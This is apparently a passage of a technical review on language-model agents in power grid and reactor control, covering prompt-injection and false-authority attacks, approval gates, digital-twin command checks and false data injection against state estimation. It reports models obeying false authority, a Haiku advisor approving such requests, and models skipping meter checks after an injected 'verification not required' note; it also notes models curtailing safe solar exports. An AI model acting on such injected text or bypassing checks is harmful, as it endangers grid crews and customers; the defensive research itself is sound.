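With ten additional layers of checks, the success rate of new attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2% against GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% against Haiku. The two models differed most when the safety advisor was added to all the other checks and the plant started in normal operation. Successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini fell from 15 to 1 out of 72, while those on Haiku rose from 24 to 31. The logs show that Haiku, as the advisor, approved many requests based on false authority that GPT-5.4 mini vetoed.

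An increase of seven sessions could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the advisor made Haiku less safe. It is better evidence that a language model reviewer may add no protection, because the message that persuades the operator can also persuade the reviewer.

Of the four models that Lee and colleagues call frontier models, two are their developers' smaller products and two are open models of moderate size. The strongest models of late 2026 might do much better, but a utility that runs an assistant on its own machines may well choose a model of about this size. The researchers also ran each model with only one random seed. In half of the configurations, the plant starts to leak coolant early in the run, which could make a loss more likely whatever the attacker writes. The leak cannot explain all the successful attacks, because many also succeeded when the plant started in normal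 operation.

### From a reactor to a grid

The methods of persuasion should carry over to grid control rooms, which also have ranks, written procedures, suppliers who send advisories, and emergencies in which people expect quick answers. False claims of authority may even be harder to resist on a grid. A transmission operator has to follow orders from its reliability coordinator, usually a different organization, so an assistant cannot distrust every instruction from outside. Software therefore has to verify the sender before the model reads the message.

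The percentages do not apply to grid operation, since they depend on how easily one wrong action leads to a loss in this simulator. A grid that satisfies the N-1 rule can survive the loss of any one line, so an attacker would usually need several bad actions, or one when the grid was already weakened. On the other hand, grid operators who are unsure cannot fall back on a shutdown, as reactor operators can while they keep the reactor cooled, because shutting down the grid causes the blackout they are trying to prevent.

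The simulated plant also gives language models far more authority than grid operators have given them so far. Five agents run the plant, and a simple program replaces the human supervisor, whereas CAISO's Genie only advises people. The results are therefore more relevant to the agents researchers have proposed than to the tools now in use.

### Approval outside the model

A utility can enforce some limits in software that the model cannot change. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant with such limits on a simulation of the Greek transmission network with 35 busbars and 46 lines. The language model can only propose to use one of nine tools. A separate program checks each proposal, and for three of the tools it waits for the operator's approval, which must be given on a dashboard and cannot be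 given in a message to the assistant. Each approval works once, expires after five minutes and covers only the exact action proposed.

Tests of the assistant covered 118 tasks, including 14 attacks such as false claims of authority and attempts to reuse an old approval. In 1,416 runs with four open models, no tool that needed approval ran without it. In a separate set of 590 runs, pressure led the main model to try 15 times to use a tool that was not on the list of permitted tools, and the program blocked every attempt.

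When Mylonas and colleagues removed the program that handled the approval step, nothing else stopped the main model from acting without approval, and it did so in all 45 runs that required approval. Thirty-six of those runs were ordinary requests and only nine were attacks, so the result does not measure how often jailbreaks succeed.

The test also leaves out the hardest parts of real operation. The three tools that need approval run a simulation of line outages and two forecasts, so none of them operates equipment. The attacks were fixed tasks, with no attacker who adapted over many turns. A test program played the operator and approved proposals automatically. In three of 60 runs, the model proposed to simulate the loss of one line when the request was for two, and the program approved it, as a tired operator might. Even careful approval shows only that someone permitted an action, so a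 physical check is still necessary to find out whether the grid can withstand it.

### Where the exclusion of jailbreaks holds

Li and colleagues excluded jailbreaks because they affect every application of language models. That reasoning holds for GAO's scenario, in which the chatbot has no connection to a utility. It also largely holds when someone gets a utility's assistant to produce forbidden text, such as an explanation of how to bypass an interlock. Although this information concerns the grid, the best remedy is the same access control a bank would use.

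The exclusion fails when the rule is an operating limit and breaking it leads to a physical action. Suppose an agent that can operate breakers is instructed not to energize a line while a crew is working there. An attacker posing as a supervisor could get it to do so by claiming that the crew has left. A similar lie could lead a bank's agent to make a payment, but the bank may be able to recover the money, whereas energizing the line could kill the crew within a second. Access control does not help, because the attacker is not asking for information. The remedy is for the command software to check the crew's clearance in the utility's own records and refuse to close the breaker until the crew has released the line, even if the agent sends the command.

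When an assistant only gives advice, the harm an attacker can do by manipulating it depends on how operators treat that advice. If they check a crew's clearance themselves, bad advice wastes a few minutes of their time. If they are used to approving whatever the assistant recommends, the result may be the same as if it could operate the breaker itself.

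## Valid commands that would harm the grid

When a language model's output is a grid command, that command can be correctly formatted and authorized but still overload a line or cut off part of the network. Neither the correct format nor an operator's approval shows how the command will affect power flows.

Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, run from a power plant to a city. Each carries 80 megawatts. An agent sends a command to open one of them. The breaker number is correct and the agent has permission to operate it. Demand in the city has not changed, so all 160 megawatts move to the remaining line, which is now 60% over its rating. The line heats up and sags, and if nobody reduces the flow, a relay may disconnect it and black out the city.

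A grid that satisfied the N-1 rule would not run this way, because a fault on either line would have the same effect. But grids do get into this state after a storm or an unexpected outage, which is also when operators most want help with switching.

A harmful command does the same damage whether hidden text in a work order led the agent to open the line or the agent confused two line names. A model could plausibly be choosing which lines to open. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a model trained to do this during wildfire shutoffs, when utilities switch off lines in dangerous weather. The model writes its choices in a restricted format so that ordinary grid software can check them.

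### A switching mistake in 2006

People have made this kind of mistake too. On the evening of November 4, 2006, the German transmission operator E.ON Netz switched off a double line so that a shipyard could move a ship down the river Ems. According to the *Final Report* by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, staff wrongly assumed, without doing the calculation, that the grid would still satisfy N-1.

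Half an hour later, the current on another line had passed the neighboring operator's warning level. E.ON Netz staff connected two busbars in a substation, again without a power-flow calculation, expecting this to lower the current by about 80 amperes. Investigators later simulated the step and found it had raised the current by 67 amperes. The line tripped immediately and others followed. The European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

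The staff were authorized to give both commands, and the equipment carried them out correctly. Stricter login checks or better-formatted commands would have changed nothing. A calculation could have shown that the second step would make the overload worse.

### Unsafe proposals without an attacker

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) measured how often language models propose harmful switching when nobody is attacking them. Five open models had to restore service after simulated faults on distribution networks, using reports that were often incomplete or wrong. Before a switch closed, a program calculated the effect and rejected the action if it would break a limit.

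Over 78,750 episodes, the program rejected 15,706 actions. When replayed on a copy of the simulated grid, 15,142 of them (96.4%) caused a physical violation. Of these, 8,165 overloaded a line or transformer, which is consistent with the models shifting customers onto a neighboring line that was already heavily loaded. In the main tests, the models proposed an unsafe action once every five or six episodes on average.

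Each model did as well as the researchers' best plan in at least half of its episodes. All five are older models small enough for a utility to run itself, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The checking program could read the true state of the simulated grid, an advantage no utility has.

### Calculating the result first

The remedy is to test each command on a network twin before releasing it. The simplest twins use the DC power-flow equations, which describe an alternating-current grid despite their name. *From State Estimation to Network Reconstruction* (2017) lists the equations' three simplifying assumptions: every voltage is close to 1 pu, the differences in voltage angle across lines are small, and lines lose no power.

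The flow on one line is then:

f = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

Here f is the active power flowing from busbar 1 to busbar 2, θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles, in radians, at the two busbars, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Engineers express f and x in per unit (pu). If 1 pu of power is 100 megawatts, the city in the example needs 1.6 pu.

Suppose each line has a reactance of 0.1 pu. With both lines in service, 1.6 = (10 + 10) × (θ₁ − θ₂), so the angle difference is 0.08 radians and each line carries 0.8 pu, or 80 megawatts. With one line open, 1.6 = 10 × (θ₁ − θ₂), so the angle difference doubles to 0.16 radians and the remaining line carries 1.6 pu, or 160 megawatts.

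For a whole network, the same relationship takes two equations:

p = AᵀBAθ

f = BAθ

- p lists the net power entering the network at each busbar, which is generation minus demand.
- θ lists the voltage angles at the busbars.
- A has a row for each line and a column for each busbar, with 1 where the line starts, −1 where it ends and 0 elsewhere. Aθ therefore gives the angle difference across every line.
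- B is a diagonal matrix that holds 1/x for each line.
- Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. It adds up the flows leaving each busbar.
- f lists the flows on all the lines.

The software sets the angle at one busbar to zero as a reference, solves the first equation for the other angles, and puts them into the second to get the flows. To simulate opening a line, it removes that line from A and B and solves again.

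### The limits and the release rule

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) builds a check of this kind for agents. An agent can request only to change a generator's output, open a line or transformer, disconnect some load, or take no action. It has no credentials for the equipment, so every request has to go through the check.

The program first confirms that the request has the right fields and that its numbers are within range. It then applies the request to a copy of the grid's current state, solves the DC equations and compares the result with a set of limits:

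| What the program checks | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Connection | No part of the network is cut off, and the equations have a solution |
| Flow fₖ on each line or transformer k | −Fₖ ≤ fₖ ≤ Fₖ, where Fₖ is its rating |
| Output of each generator | Between the generator's minimum and maximum, including the generator that balances supply and demand |
| Disconnected load | Below one limit for all customers and another for critical ones |

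Together these conditions define a safe set, S. The release rule is:

G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] × 1[T(x, a) ∈ S]

In this rule, x is the estimated state of the grid, a is the requested action, and T(x, a) is the state the twin calculates that the action would produce. Each bracketed term equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The program releases the command only if G = 1. In the two-line example, the calculated flow of 160 megawatts exceeds the rating of 100 megawatts, so G = 0. The program sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits the action would break, and refers the decision to an operator.

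The rule does not depend on the text that led to the request, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising a malicious instruction. For the same reason, the rule cannot detect a harmful purpose behind a command that stays within every limit, such as one that needlessly disconnects a few customers but that the grid can physically tolerate.

Other industries can use the same idea. *OperAItor* (2026) compares methods, including a digital twin, for checking the commands a model sends to a simulated chemical plant. These checks are needed because a command there can also be within its permitted range and still push the process toward an emergency shutdown. A grid operator cannot reuse a chemical company's equations and limits, however.

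### What the TwinGridShield test measured

Rafy tested the check in 1,000 trials on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with 14 busbars, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. Loads varied between trials, and half the trials represented an attack. The proposals came from a program that chose actions at random, not from a language model. Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe action with a probability of 84% under attack and 6% otherwise, and it produced 421 unsafe proposals in the 500 attack trials and 40 in the other 500.

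| Check before release | Unsafe commands released under attack, out of 421 | Unsafe commands released without an attack, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 40 |
| Format only | 421 | 40 |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| Network twin | 0 | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every proposal was correctly formed. The text filter looked for visible signs of an attack. Rafy had attached such signs to two of the four simulated kinds of injection, so the filter's result of about half follows from the setup. The last column is more informative about text filters in general, because there is no attack text to find when a harmful command comes from an ordinary mistake.

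Of the 461 commands that the twin rejected, 330 would have overloaded a line or transformer and 66 would have cut off part of the network. The rest would have disconnected too much load. The twin blocked no safe commands.

Rafy chose the rate, so the figure of 421 in 500 does not show how often an attacker could mislead a real model. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same equations, ratings and limits decided both which actions counted as unsafe and which the check would release. A correctly written program had to score zero, and Rafy presents the result as a test of whether the program follows its own rule.

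The checks are unlikely to be too slow for practical use. Half of them took 0.18 milliseconds or less. Checks on a real transmission network would take longer because it is far larger, but operators take seconds or minutes to make a decision.

### When the twin is wrong

Rafy's more useful experiment gave the check inaccurate information. One set of trials added random errors to the loads, in both directions. In another, the real rating of every line and transformer was lower than in the twin. The table gives the share of truly unsafe actions that the check accepted.

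| Size of the error | Loads wrong by up to this much | Real ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Suppose the digital twin lists a line's rating as 100 megawatts when the real rating is 80, and an action would put 90 megawatts on the line. The program compares 90 with 100 and releases the command. This overloads the line by 12.5%, but the log records the action as safe.

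Load errors did less harm than rating errors because an overestimate at one busbar can offset an underestimate at another, whereas every rating was overestimated. A utility is unlikely to have overestimated every rating by 20%, so 30.09% is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Rafy also had to invent the ratings because the test network does not come with usable ones. But a single overestimated rating is enough to cause harm if the command loads that line.

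The 2006 blackout involved an error of this kind. The first line to trip had a relay at each end, with E.ON Netz's set to disconnect it at 3,000 amperes and the neighboring operator's at 2,100. UCTE reports that E.ON Netz's dispatchers did not know about the lower setting, although the neighbor said it had supplied the figure years earlier. E.ON Netz's own limit allowed 2,550 amperes for up to an hour. A twin that used only this limit could have approved a current high enough to trip the line, even if it had calculated the current correctly.

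If a safety margin limited lines to 80% of their listed rating, the program would reject the 90-megawatt flow. It would also reject that flow on a line that could carry 100 megawatts, which might prevent operators from restoring power to customers. A utility could reduce these unnecessary rejections by using larger margins only for equipment whose ratings it has not verified recently.

The DC equations also cannot be used to detect voltage problems, such as a command that would raise a busbar to 1.08 pu, because they assume that every voltage is near nominal. Detecting these problems takes a full AC calculation, which includes voltages and reactive power. An agent described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* used one to simulate the loss of a line. It found excessive voltage at two busbars, lowered the generators' voltage settings and repeated the calculation to confirm that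 the problem was gone.

TwinGridShield also omits the N-1 check. It calculates the state immediately after a command, but not whether the grid could then survive a fault. It would probably have approved the first switching operation in 2006, since the line that later tripped was still within its limits a few minutes afterward. Adding the N-1 check to the 14-bus test would require 25 more calculations per command, one for the loss of each of the 20 lines and transformers and five generators. At 0.18 milliseconds each, these would take about 5 milliseconds.

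Better equations do not help if their inputs are wrong. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, points out that an agent and its twin usually rely on the same records and measurements, so an accidental or deliberate error in them can mislead both.

### When the grid is already overloaded

A program that releases a command only if every limit will hold afterward can block corrective commands in an emergency. If two lines are overloaded and each needs a separate action, the program rejects the first action because it leaves one line overloaded. Both lines then stay overloaded, however good the agent's plan is.

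Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, designed a check for this situation. It uses a full AC calculation and releases an action if it overloads no additional line and makes no existing overload materially worse. After a rejection, the model can propose something else. The researchers compared this with other rules on a small simulated network, using the open model Qwen3-14B:

| Rule for releasing an action | Recoveries in three selected scenarios | Recoveries in all 24 scenarios |
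|---|---|---|
| Every limit must hold afterward | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Total overload may rise by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No additional line may become overloaded | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| No additional overload, and none materially worse | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

Without a check, the model recovered the grid in only one of the 21 attempts in the selected scenarios. The check therefore prevented harm and, by rejecting poor actions, also made the model keep looking for better ones. Its advantage over a total score is real but smaller than the first column suggests, because the total score did much better across all 24 scenarios than in the selected ones.

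An action can lower the total overload score and still be dangerous. If two lines each have an overload score of 10, an action that changes the scores to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but brings the first line much closer to failure. In 120 cases built to exploit this weakness, the total-score rule accepted 43 harmful actions, the rule against additional overloads accepted 11, and the complete rule accepted none.

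Zhou and colleagues also let an attacker rewrite the model's instructions and insert false text into everything it read. In 60 attempts, the attacker never left the grid worse off than if nobody had acted, and never got the system to report a recovery while lines were still overloaded. But the study counted only these two outcomes as successful attacks. Some attacks told the model to make tiny, harmless adjustments that fixed nothing. Each adjustment can pass the check, and the overloaded line may trip in the meantime. An operator therefore also needs a time limit after which a person or conventional software takes over.

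The rule lets an existing overload grow by about 5% at each step to accommodate actions that cannot be finely adjusted. Over eight steps, these increases could compound to 48% (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48). Comparing each result with the original overload as well as the previous one would prevent this. The protection also assumes that the simulator behaves exactly like the live grid, which was true in the experiments because the live grid was also a simulation.

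### Limiting the model to choosing tools

Another approach is to give the model no ability to command equipment. Mylonas and colleagues' Greek control-room design, whose approval step blocked unauthorized actions, uses the model to choose an analysis tool, fill in the request and explain the result. Conventional software does the calculation and writes every number the operator sees. The model refers to a result by a label, such as F1, and the software inserts the value with its unit, time and source. If the model writes a number itself, the software withholds the answer and displays a standard summary of the results.

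With these controls, every number the model gave came from a calculation or a validated request, but without them the same model gave properly supported numbers in only 107 of 273 answers.

The model can return a genuine number that doesn't answer the operator's question. In 11 of 310 ordinary requests, it chose the wrong tool or filled in the request incorrectly. In three of the 60 requests for a power-flow simulation, it selected the wrong hour. An operator who planned to open a line at 6 p.m. might then see flows for 5 p.m., before the evening peak. The operator can catch the mistake only by reading the line of the answer that states the hour.

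Mylonas and colleagues' software also handles failed calculations safely. If a power-flow program finds no solution, the software reports that the assessment is unavailable. A careless design could instead count zero violations and report that the grid is secure.

This design prevents the model from sending a harmful command, but an operator who trusts the model's explanation can still send one. A utility can guard against this by testing the operator's commands on the network twin, as well as the agent's. After the 2006 blackout, UCTE recommended that operators regularly test their planned remedies by simulation, and that advice applies equally to remedies a language model suggests.

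## False measurements that mislead both the model and its safety check

An agent and its network twin usually work from the same estimate of the grid's current state, so falsified readings can lead the agent to propose a harmful command and the twin to approve it. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure. Checks such as TwinGridShield cannot detect it, because they do not test whether the estimate is correct.

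### How false readings pass the estimator's test

State estimation finds the state that best fits the readings. If the squared differences between the readings and the values expected from that state add up to more than a threshold, the software raises an alarm. Engineers choose the threshold so that ordinary meter errors rarely trigger the alarm, for example only 1% of the time. They call this check bad-data detection. It is unrelated to "bad data injection", Li and colleagues' term for misleading text.

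This test detects only disagreement between readings. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a busbar on one line and leave on two others, which carry 60 and 40. If the first meter breaks and shows 70, the readings no longer add up and the alarm goes off. If the three meters show 70, 42 and 28, all of them are wrong but they still add up, so the alarm stays off. An attacker can deliberately choose a set of errors like this, which random faults would hardly ever produce.

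*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) introduced this attack and proved that, under the DC equations, a suitable set of false readings leaves the differences between measured and estimated values unchanged. Existing tests for several related errors at once relied on the same differences, so they failed too. On a simulated network with 300 busbars and 1,122 meters, falsifying ten meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) describes the same weakness on a network of 14 busbars. The falsified flows differed in size from the real ones but rose and fell with them, and the estimated state shifted accordingly.

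The attack is harder in practice than in a simulation. In a longer version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that the attacker has to know the network's current connections, which change with daily maintenance and unexpected outages. Normally only control centers have that information, although a language model that leaks operating data could supply some of it, as Ruan and colleagues warned. The attacker also has to reach the meters, many of which are in protected substations. Experienced operators may still notice something is wrong.

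Misleading the estimator does not necessarily damage the grid. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021) modeled the rest of the control-room software too and found that the published attacks do not easily overload a transmission grid. That software keeps some spare capacity on the grid in case other equipment fails. Even a more sophisticated attack could cause an overload only after something else had failed.

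### Why solar telemetry is easier to falsify

Transmission networks have more meters than the estimator needs, so most readings can be checked against others. Local distribution networks have far fewer. Operators fill the gaps with pseudo-measurements, values inferred from typical or past consumption, according to *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026).

These inferred values are too rough to expose a false reading. Suppose a utility forecasts that the customers on a street will use 200 kilowatts, and the street's solar panels report 50 kilowatts less than they produce. The estimator can fit the false reading by lowering its estimate of customer use to 150 kilowatts, which is 25% below the forecast and well within ordinary forecasting error. In Xia's simulated network, when a typical solar power reading changed, its estimated value shifted by about 99%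 of that change. An error of 100 kilowatts would therefore widen the gap between the reading and its estimated value by only about 1 kilowatt.

Solar readings also pass through systems that the utility does not control. Many rooftop inverters, which convert the panels' output to alternating current, report to their manufacturer's cloud service. Others report to an aggregator, a company that manages many small systems together. An attacker who broke into one of these services could falsify readings from thousands of homes at once. The security company Forescout (2025) announced 46 flaws in products from three of the world's ten leading inverter makers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some of the flaws would have let an attacker take over Growatt customers' systems through the cloud. The manufacturers have since fixed all 46.

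Attackers have already reached the equipment that connects larger solar and wind farms to the grid. On December 29, 2025, they damaged devices at 30 or more farms in Poland, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. They got in through internet-facing devices that did not require a second login factor, and many devices behind these still had default passwords. The attackers disabled the remote terminal units, which cut the farms' links to the local grid operators, but the farms kept generating power.

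CERT Polska reports no falsified readings, but the attackers were able to replace the software on some of the terminal units. Someone who can do that could probably also make a unit report false values, which an operator would find much harder to detect than a lost link.

### An unsafe request that looks safe

Solar panels raise the voltage on a local line when they export power to it, so an operator may cap exports from some of them on a sunny day with low demand. The owner or aggregator later asks the operator to lift the cap, and an agent could handle such requests.

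Suppose the voltage limit is 1.05 pu, the true voltage at the end of the line is 1.044, and lifting the cap would raise it by 0.010. The voltage would then be 1.054, so the operator should refuse. The table shows how the decision depends on the starting voltage that the check uses.

| Source of the starting voltage | Starting voltage (pu) | After adding 0.010 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.044 | 1.054 | Refuse |
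| Falsified estimate | 1.036 | 1.046 | Approve |
| Independent meter | 1.043 | 1.053 | Refuse |
| Independent meter that reads 0.4% too low | 1.0398 | 1.0498 | Approve |

The independent meter can be slightly wrong and still reveal the breach, as in the third row. However, an error of 0.4% is enough to hide it, and such errors are realistic. Blakely, Reno and Ashok report in *AMI Data Quality and Collection Method Considerations* that US standards define meter classes with maximum errors of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, and that meters in the field often have a constant bias. A bias in the other direction would block a safe request. If the true voltage were 1.037, the action would raise it only to 1.047, but with a meter that read 0.4% too high, the calculated result would be 1.051.

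A sustained voltage of 1.054 pu can shorten the life of customers' appliances, but it will not black out a neighborhood. If the voltage goes higher, inverters may disconnect automatically. The harm would be greater if an attacker got many such requests approved at the same time.

### Testing checks against a hidden grid

In November 2026, Xia tested several checks on a simulation of the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local distribution line, with 26 solar power systems added. One simulation represented the true grid. A second represented the operator's twin and used only the records and measurements that an operator would have. The checks could therefore be wrong about the true grid, which was impossible in TwinGridShield's main test.

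The test used 1,654 requests to lift export caps, each equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The true voltage after lifting the cap was 1.04 to 1.0495 pu for safe requests and 1.0505 to 1.065 pu for unsafe ones. In some cases the operator's information was accurate, and in others Xia introduced one of eight kinds of false readings or wrong records. In the main attack, the attacker controlled every reading from the solar systems and knew the operator's model, but could not alter SCADA or smart meter readings.

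A twin with bad-data detection approved only 3% of unsafe requests when given accurate information, but 95% under the main attack. The attack typically raised the bad-data test's total by 0.9, far less than the rise of about 30 needed to trigger the alarm.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
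| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Twin, then ask the solar systems for four voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Twin, then compare four smart-meter voltages with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Twin, then add the predicted rise to four smart-meter voltages | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, followed by a partial trial of the action | 3.1% | 22% |

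Safety margins helped little because an attacker who knows the margin can choose false values that fall just within it. Asking the solar systems for their measurements again did not help because the attacker sent the same false values.

The fifth and sixth rows use the same kind of meter readings, but their results differ greatly. In the worked example, the meter reads 1.043 and the estimate is 1.036, a difference of 0.007. The typical constant error of the simulated smart meters was 0.3%, or about 0.003, so a test that flagged a difference of 0.007 would often raise false alarms. If the check instead adds the predicted rise to the meter reading, it gets 1.053 and refuses, without having to determine whether anyone has attacked the estimate.

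The attack figures come from 147 unsafe requests, so the true rate for the best check could plausibly be from 1.3% to 7.3%, still far below 95%. The attacker was also unusually powerful. A weaker attacker, who controlled only the readings of the systems that made the request, got 39% of unsafe requests past the twin with bad-data detection and again got 3% past the best check. Attackers who knew how each check worked got more unsafe requests past all of them, but the check that recalculated from meter readings, once improved, still performed best.

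Every safe request in the test ended within 1% of the limit, and recalculating from the meters rejected 22% of them. It rejected 56% of those that ended within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those that ended between 0.75% and 1% below it. A utility could therefore reserve this check for requests that the twin predicts will end close to the limit. A rejected request goes to a human operator, so the utility loses some staff time and some solar energy.

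### Why the same readings helped the estimator less

It might seem simpler to give the smart-meter readings to the estimator and let the twin work from the improved estimate. Xia compared the two methods after tuning them to reject safe requests about equally often. The estimator with the extra readings led the twin to approve 31.9% of unsafe requests, compared with 8.4% when the check recalculated from the same readings. (The second figure is higher than the 3.2% in the table because the tuning made the check less strict.)

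The estimator receives four true voltages from smart meters along with dozens of false readings that agree with one another and appear about as accurate, so its estimate stays close to the false readings. Adding the four voltages typically removed only 16% of the error the attack had caused. In the worked example, this would raise the falsified estimate from 1.036 to about 1.037, and the twin would predict 1.047 and approve.

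An operator can give solar readings much less weight in the estimator. This reduced unsafe approvals to 10.4%, close enough to 8.4% that the difference could be due to chance. But the operator has to decide in advance which readings are suspect, then retune the estimator and its alarm. When only one aggregator's readings were false, the retuned estimator did better than the recalculation because it had many genuine readings to offset the false ones.

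### Wrong records without an attacker

Mistakes in a utility's own records can mislead the agent and the twin in the same way. The main part of a local line usually has three live wires, called phases, and most houses connect to only one. If the records list a house's solar panels on phase A when they are on phase B, the twin predicts a voltage rise on the wrong wire.

Utility records commonly list the wrong phase for a meter. In *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method*, Lee, Rehm and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors among 3,961 meters on 13 lines in North Carolina. Utility engineers checked the suspicious meters in the field and confirmed that 191, or about 5% of the total, had the wrong phase on record. One line had 80 of these errors, and six lines had none. *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage* (2019) reports that 9% of customers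 on another line had wrong phase labels.

When Xia recorded one solar installation on the wrong phase, the digital twin with bad-data detection approved 42% of unsafe requests, even though no measurements were falsified. Recalculating from smart-meter readings reduced this only to 28%. The meters' phase labels come from the same records the twin uses, so the check can assign a correct reading to the wrong phase.

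The partial trial is more useful here. The operator first lifts the cap by a quarter or half of the requested amount, then compares the actual rise in voltage with the predicted one. A meter's constant bias does not affect this comparison, because it shifts the readings before and after the trial equally. Recalculation and the trial together reduced unsafe approvals to 12%. When the trial was small, the difference was often too small to distinguish from meter noise.

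Larger mistakes were easier to detect. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, bad-data detection prevented every unsafe approval, but it also blocked every safe request until someone corrected the record.

### What makes a measurement independent

A smart meter is useful in this role because its readings reach the utility without passing through the inverter maker's cloud, but that separation depends on how the utility has built its networks. In Poland, the December 2025 attackers also got from a wind farm into the control network of a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. They went through a private mobile data network run by the local grid operator, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attack stopped a turbine, but no customers lost heat or power.

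The operator's network allowed any connected device to contact any other, which CERT Polska found to be common in Poland. If a utility's smart meters and solar farms shared such a network, a single break-in might reach both, so matching readings from the two would be weak evidence that the readings were correct. CERT Polska advises companies to block connections between devices on these networks and, if they cannot verify the network's security themselves, to trust it no more than the internet.

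The check also needs recent readings. In the US data that Blakely and colleagues cite, most residential smart meters recorded once an hour, and an hour-old voltage reading is of little use on a day with passing clouds. Xia assumes the utility can request a new reading, which takes minutes. That is fast enough for lifting an export cap but too slow for many emergencies.

Reading more meters makes the check approve fewer unsafe requests but reject more safe ones. With one meter, the best check approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With 16 meters, it approved 0.2% and rejected 37%, because each additional meter is another chance for an error to push the result over the limit. More accurate meters reduce both error rates. When the meters' typical constant error fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the share of unsafe requests approved by recalculation without the trial fell from 4.0%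 to 1.4%, and the share of safe requests it rejected fell from 36% to 9%.

If the check reads the meters where the estimate shows the highest voltage, an attacker can falsify the estimate so that the check misses the real trouble spot. Choosing meters this way raised unsafe approvals from 3.2% to 15%. Reading the meters where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise is safer, because false readings affect that prediction much less.

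### Language models that can consult the meters

The results so far apply to any source of requests, including a person or an ordinary program. Xia then had three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on the requests. Each model could run the estimator and the twin, read up to 12 smart meters, and try part of the action once. It could then approve, reduce or reject the request, or pass it to a person. The tools labeled each result with its source, but in the basic test the models were not told to check one source against another.

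The models usually checked the smart meters unprompted, found voltages above the estimate, and reduced, rejected or passed on the request. Xia had expected them to be misled, as the twin had been. A simple program that relied on the estimate approved all of the same unsafe requests.

In another test, the request came with a note from the aggregator saying that verification was not required. An aggregator has no authority to decide that, so the note is a prompt injection. The false readings hide the danger, and the note is meant to keep the model from checking for it.

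| Model | Episodes in which it read smart meters | Violations with false data alone | Violations with false data and the note | Violations with a wrong phase record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 0 of 58 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 0 of 58 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 |
| Opus 5.5 | 97% | 0 of 58 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 |

Each fraction counts unsafe requests that ended with the voltage over the limit. Haiku had two such requests and approved both without reading any meters. Sonnet had one and read 12 meters before approving it, but all 12 were at the solar systems that had made the request, and none was where the twin predicted the largest voltage rise.

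These numbers are too small to rank the models. If Haiku and Opus were equally vulnerable to the note, two violations would both be Haiku's about a quarter of the time. Haiku's two violations in 29 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 23%, and Opus's zero with a rate as high as 12%.

Across all three models, false data alone caused no violations in 174 decisions, and Xia calculates that the true rate is probably below 2.1%. But the 174 decisions came from only 29 requests, each tested with two versions of the attack on three models, so they provide less evidence than 174 separate requests would. All the requests came from a single simulated line, and the attacker did not adapt to the models' habit of checking. The test does show that these models can detect false data if they have another source to consult, but a utility's assistant without access to smart meters could not have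 done the same.

Three violations with the note and none without it is also weak statistical evidence that the note did harm. The records of the models' actions are stronger evidence. Under false data alone, no model approved an unsafe request in full, but with the note Haiku did so twice without looking at a meter. A single sentence can therefore stop a model from making a check it would otherwise have made, although the test is too small to show how often.

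The models' caution also limited solar exports when the readings were accurate and the request was safe. They allowed only 68% to 76% of the requested increase, while the simple program, combined with Xia's best check, allowed 96%.

A utility can run that check outside the model, so a note cannot make the model skip it. The check blocked every violation that had occurred with the note when it was applied to the three models' decisions. Across all the tests with false data, none of the 261 unsafe requests led to a violation, but with wrong phase records, one of 69 did.

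Xia also offered the check to Haiku and Sonnet as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them, even though some requests carried the note. Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations among 164 unsafe requests when the check was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

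Nearly all of these violations happened because the phase records were wrong and the check had approved the action. Correcting the records can prevent this, but forcing a model to use the check cannot. The method that Lee, Rehm and colleagues used to find wrong labels in North Carolina needs only the power and voltage readings that smart meters already collect.

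## Tampered models, vendor updates and loss of service

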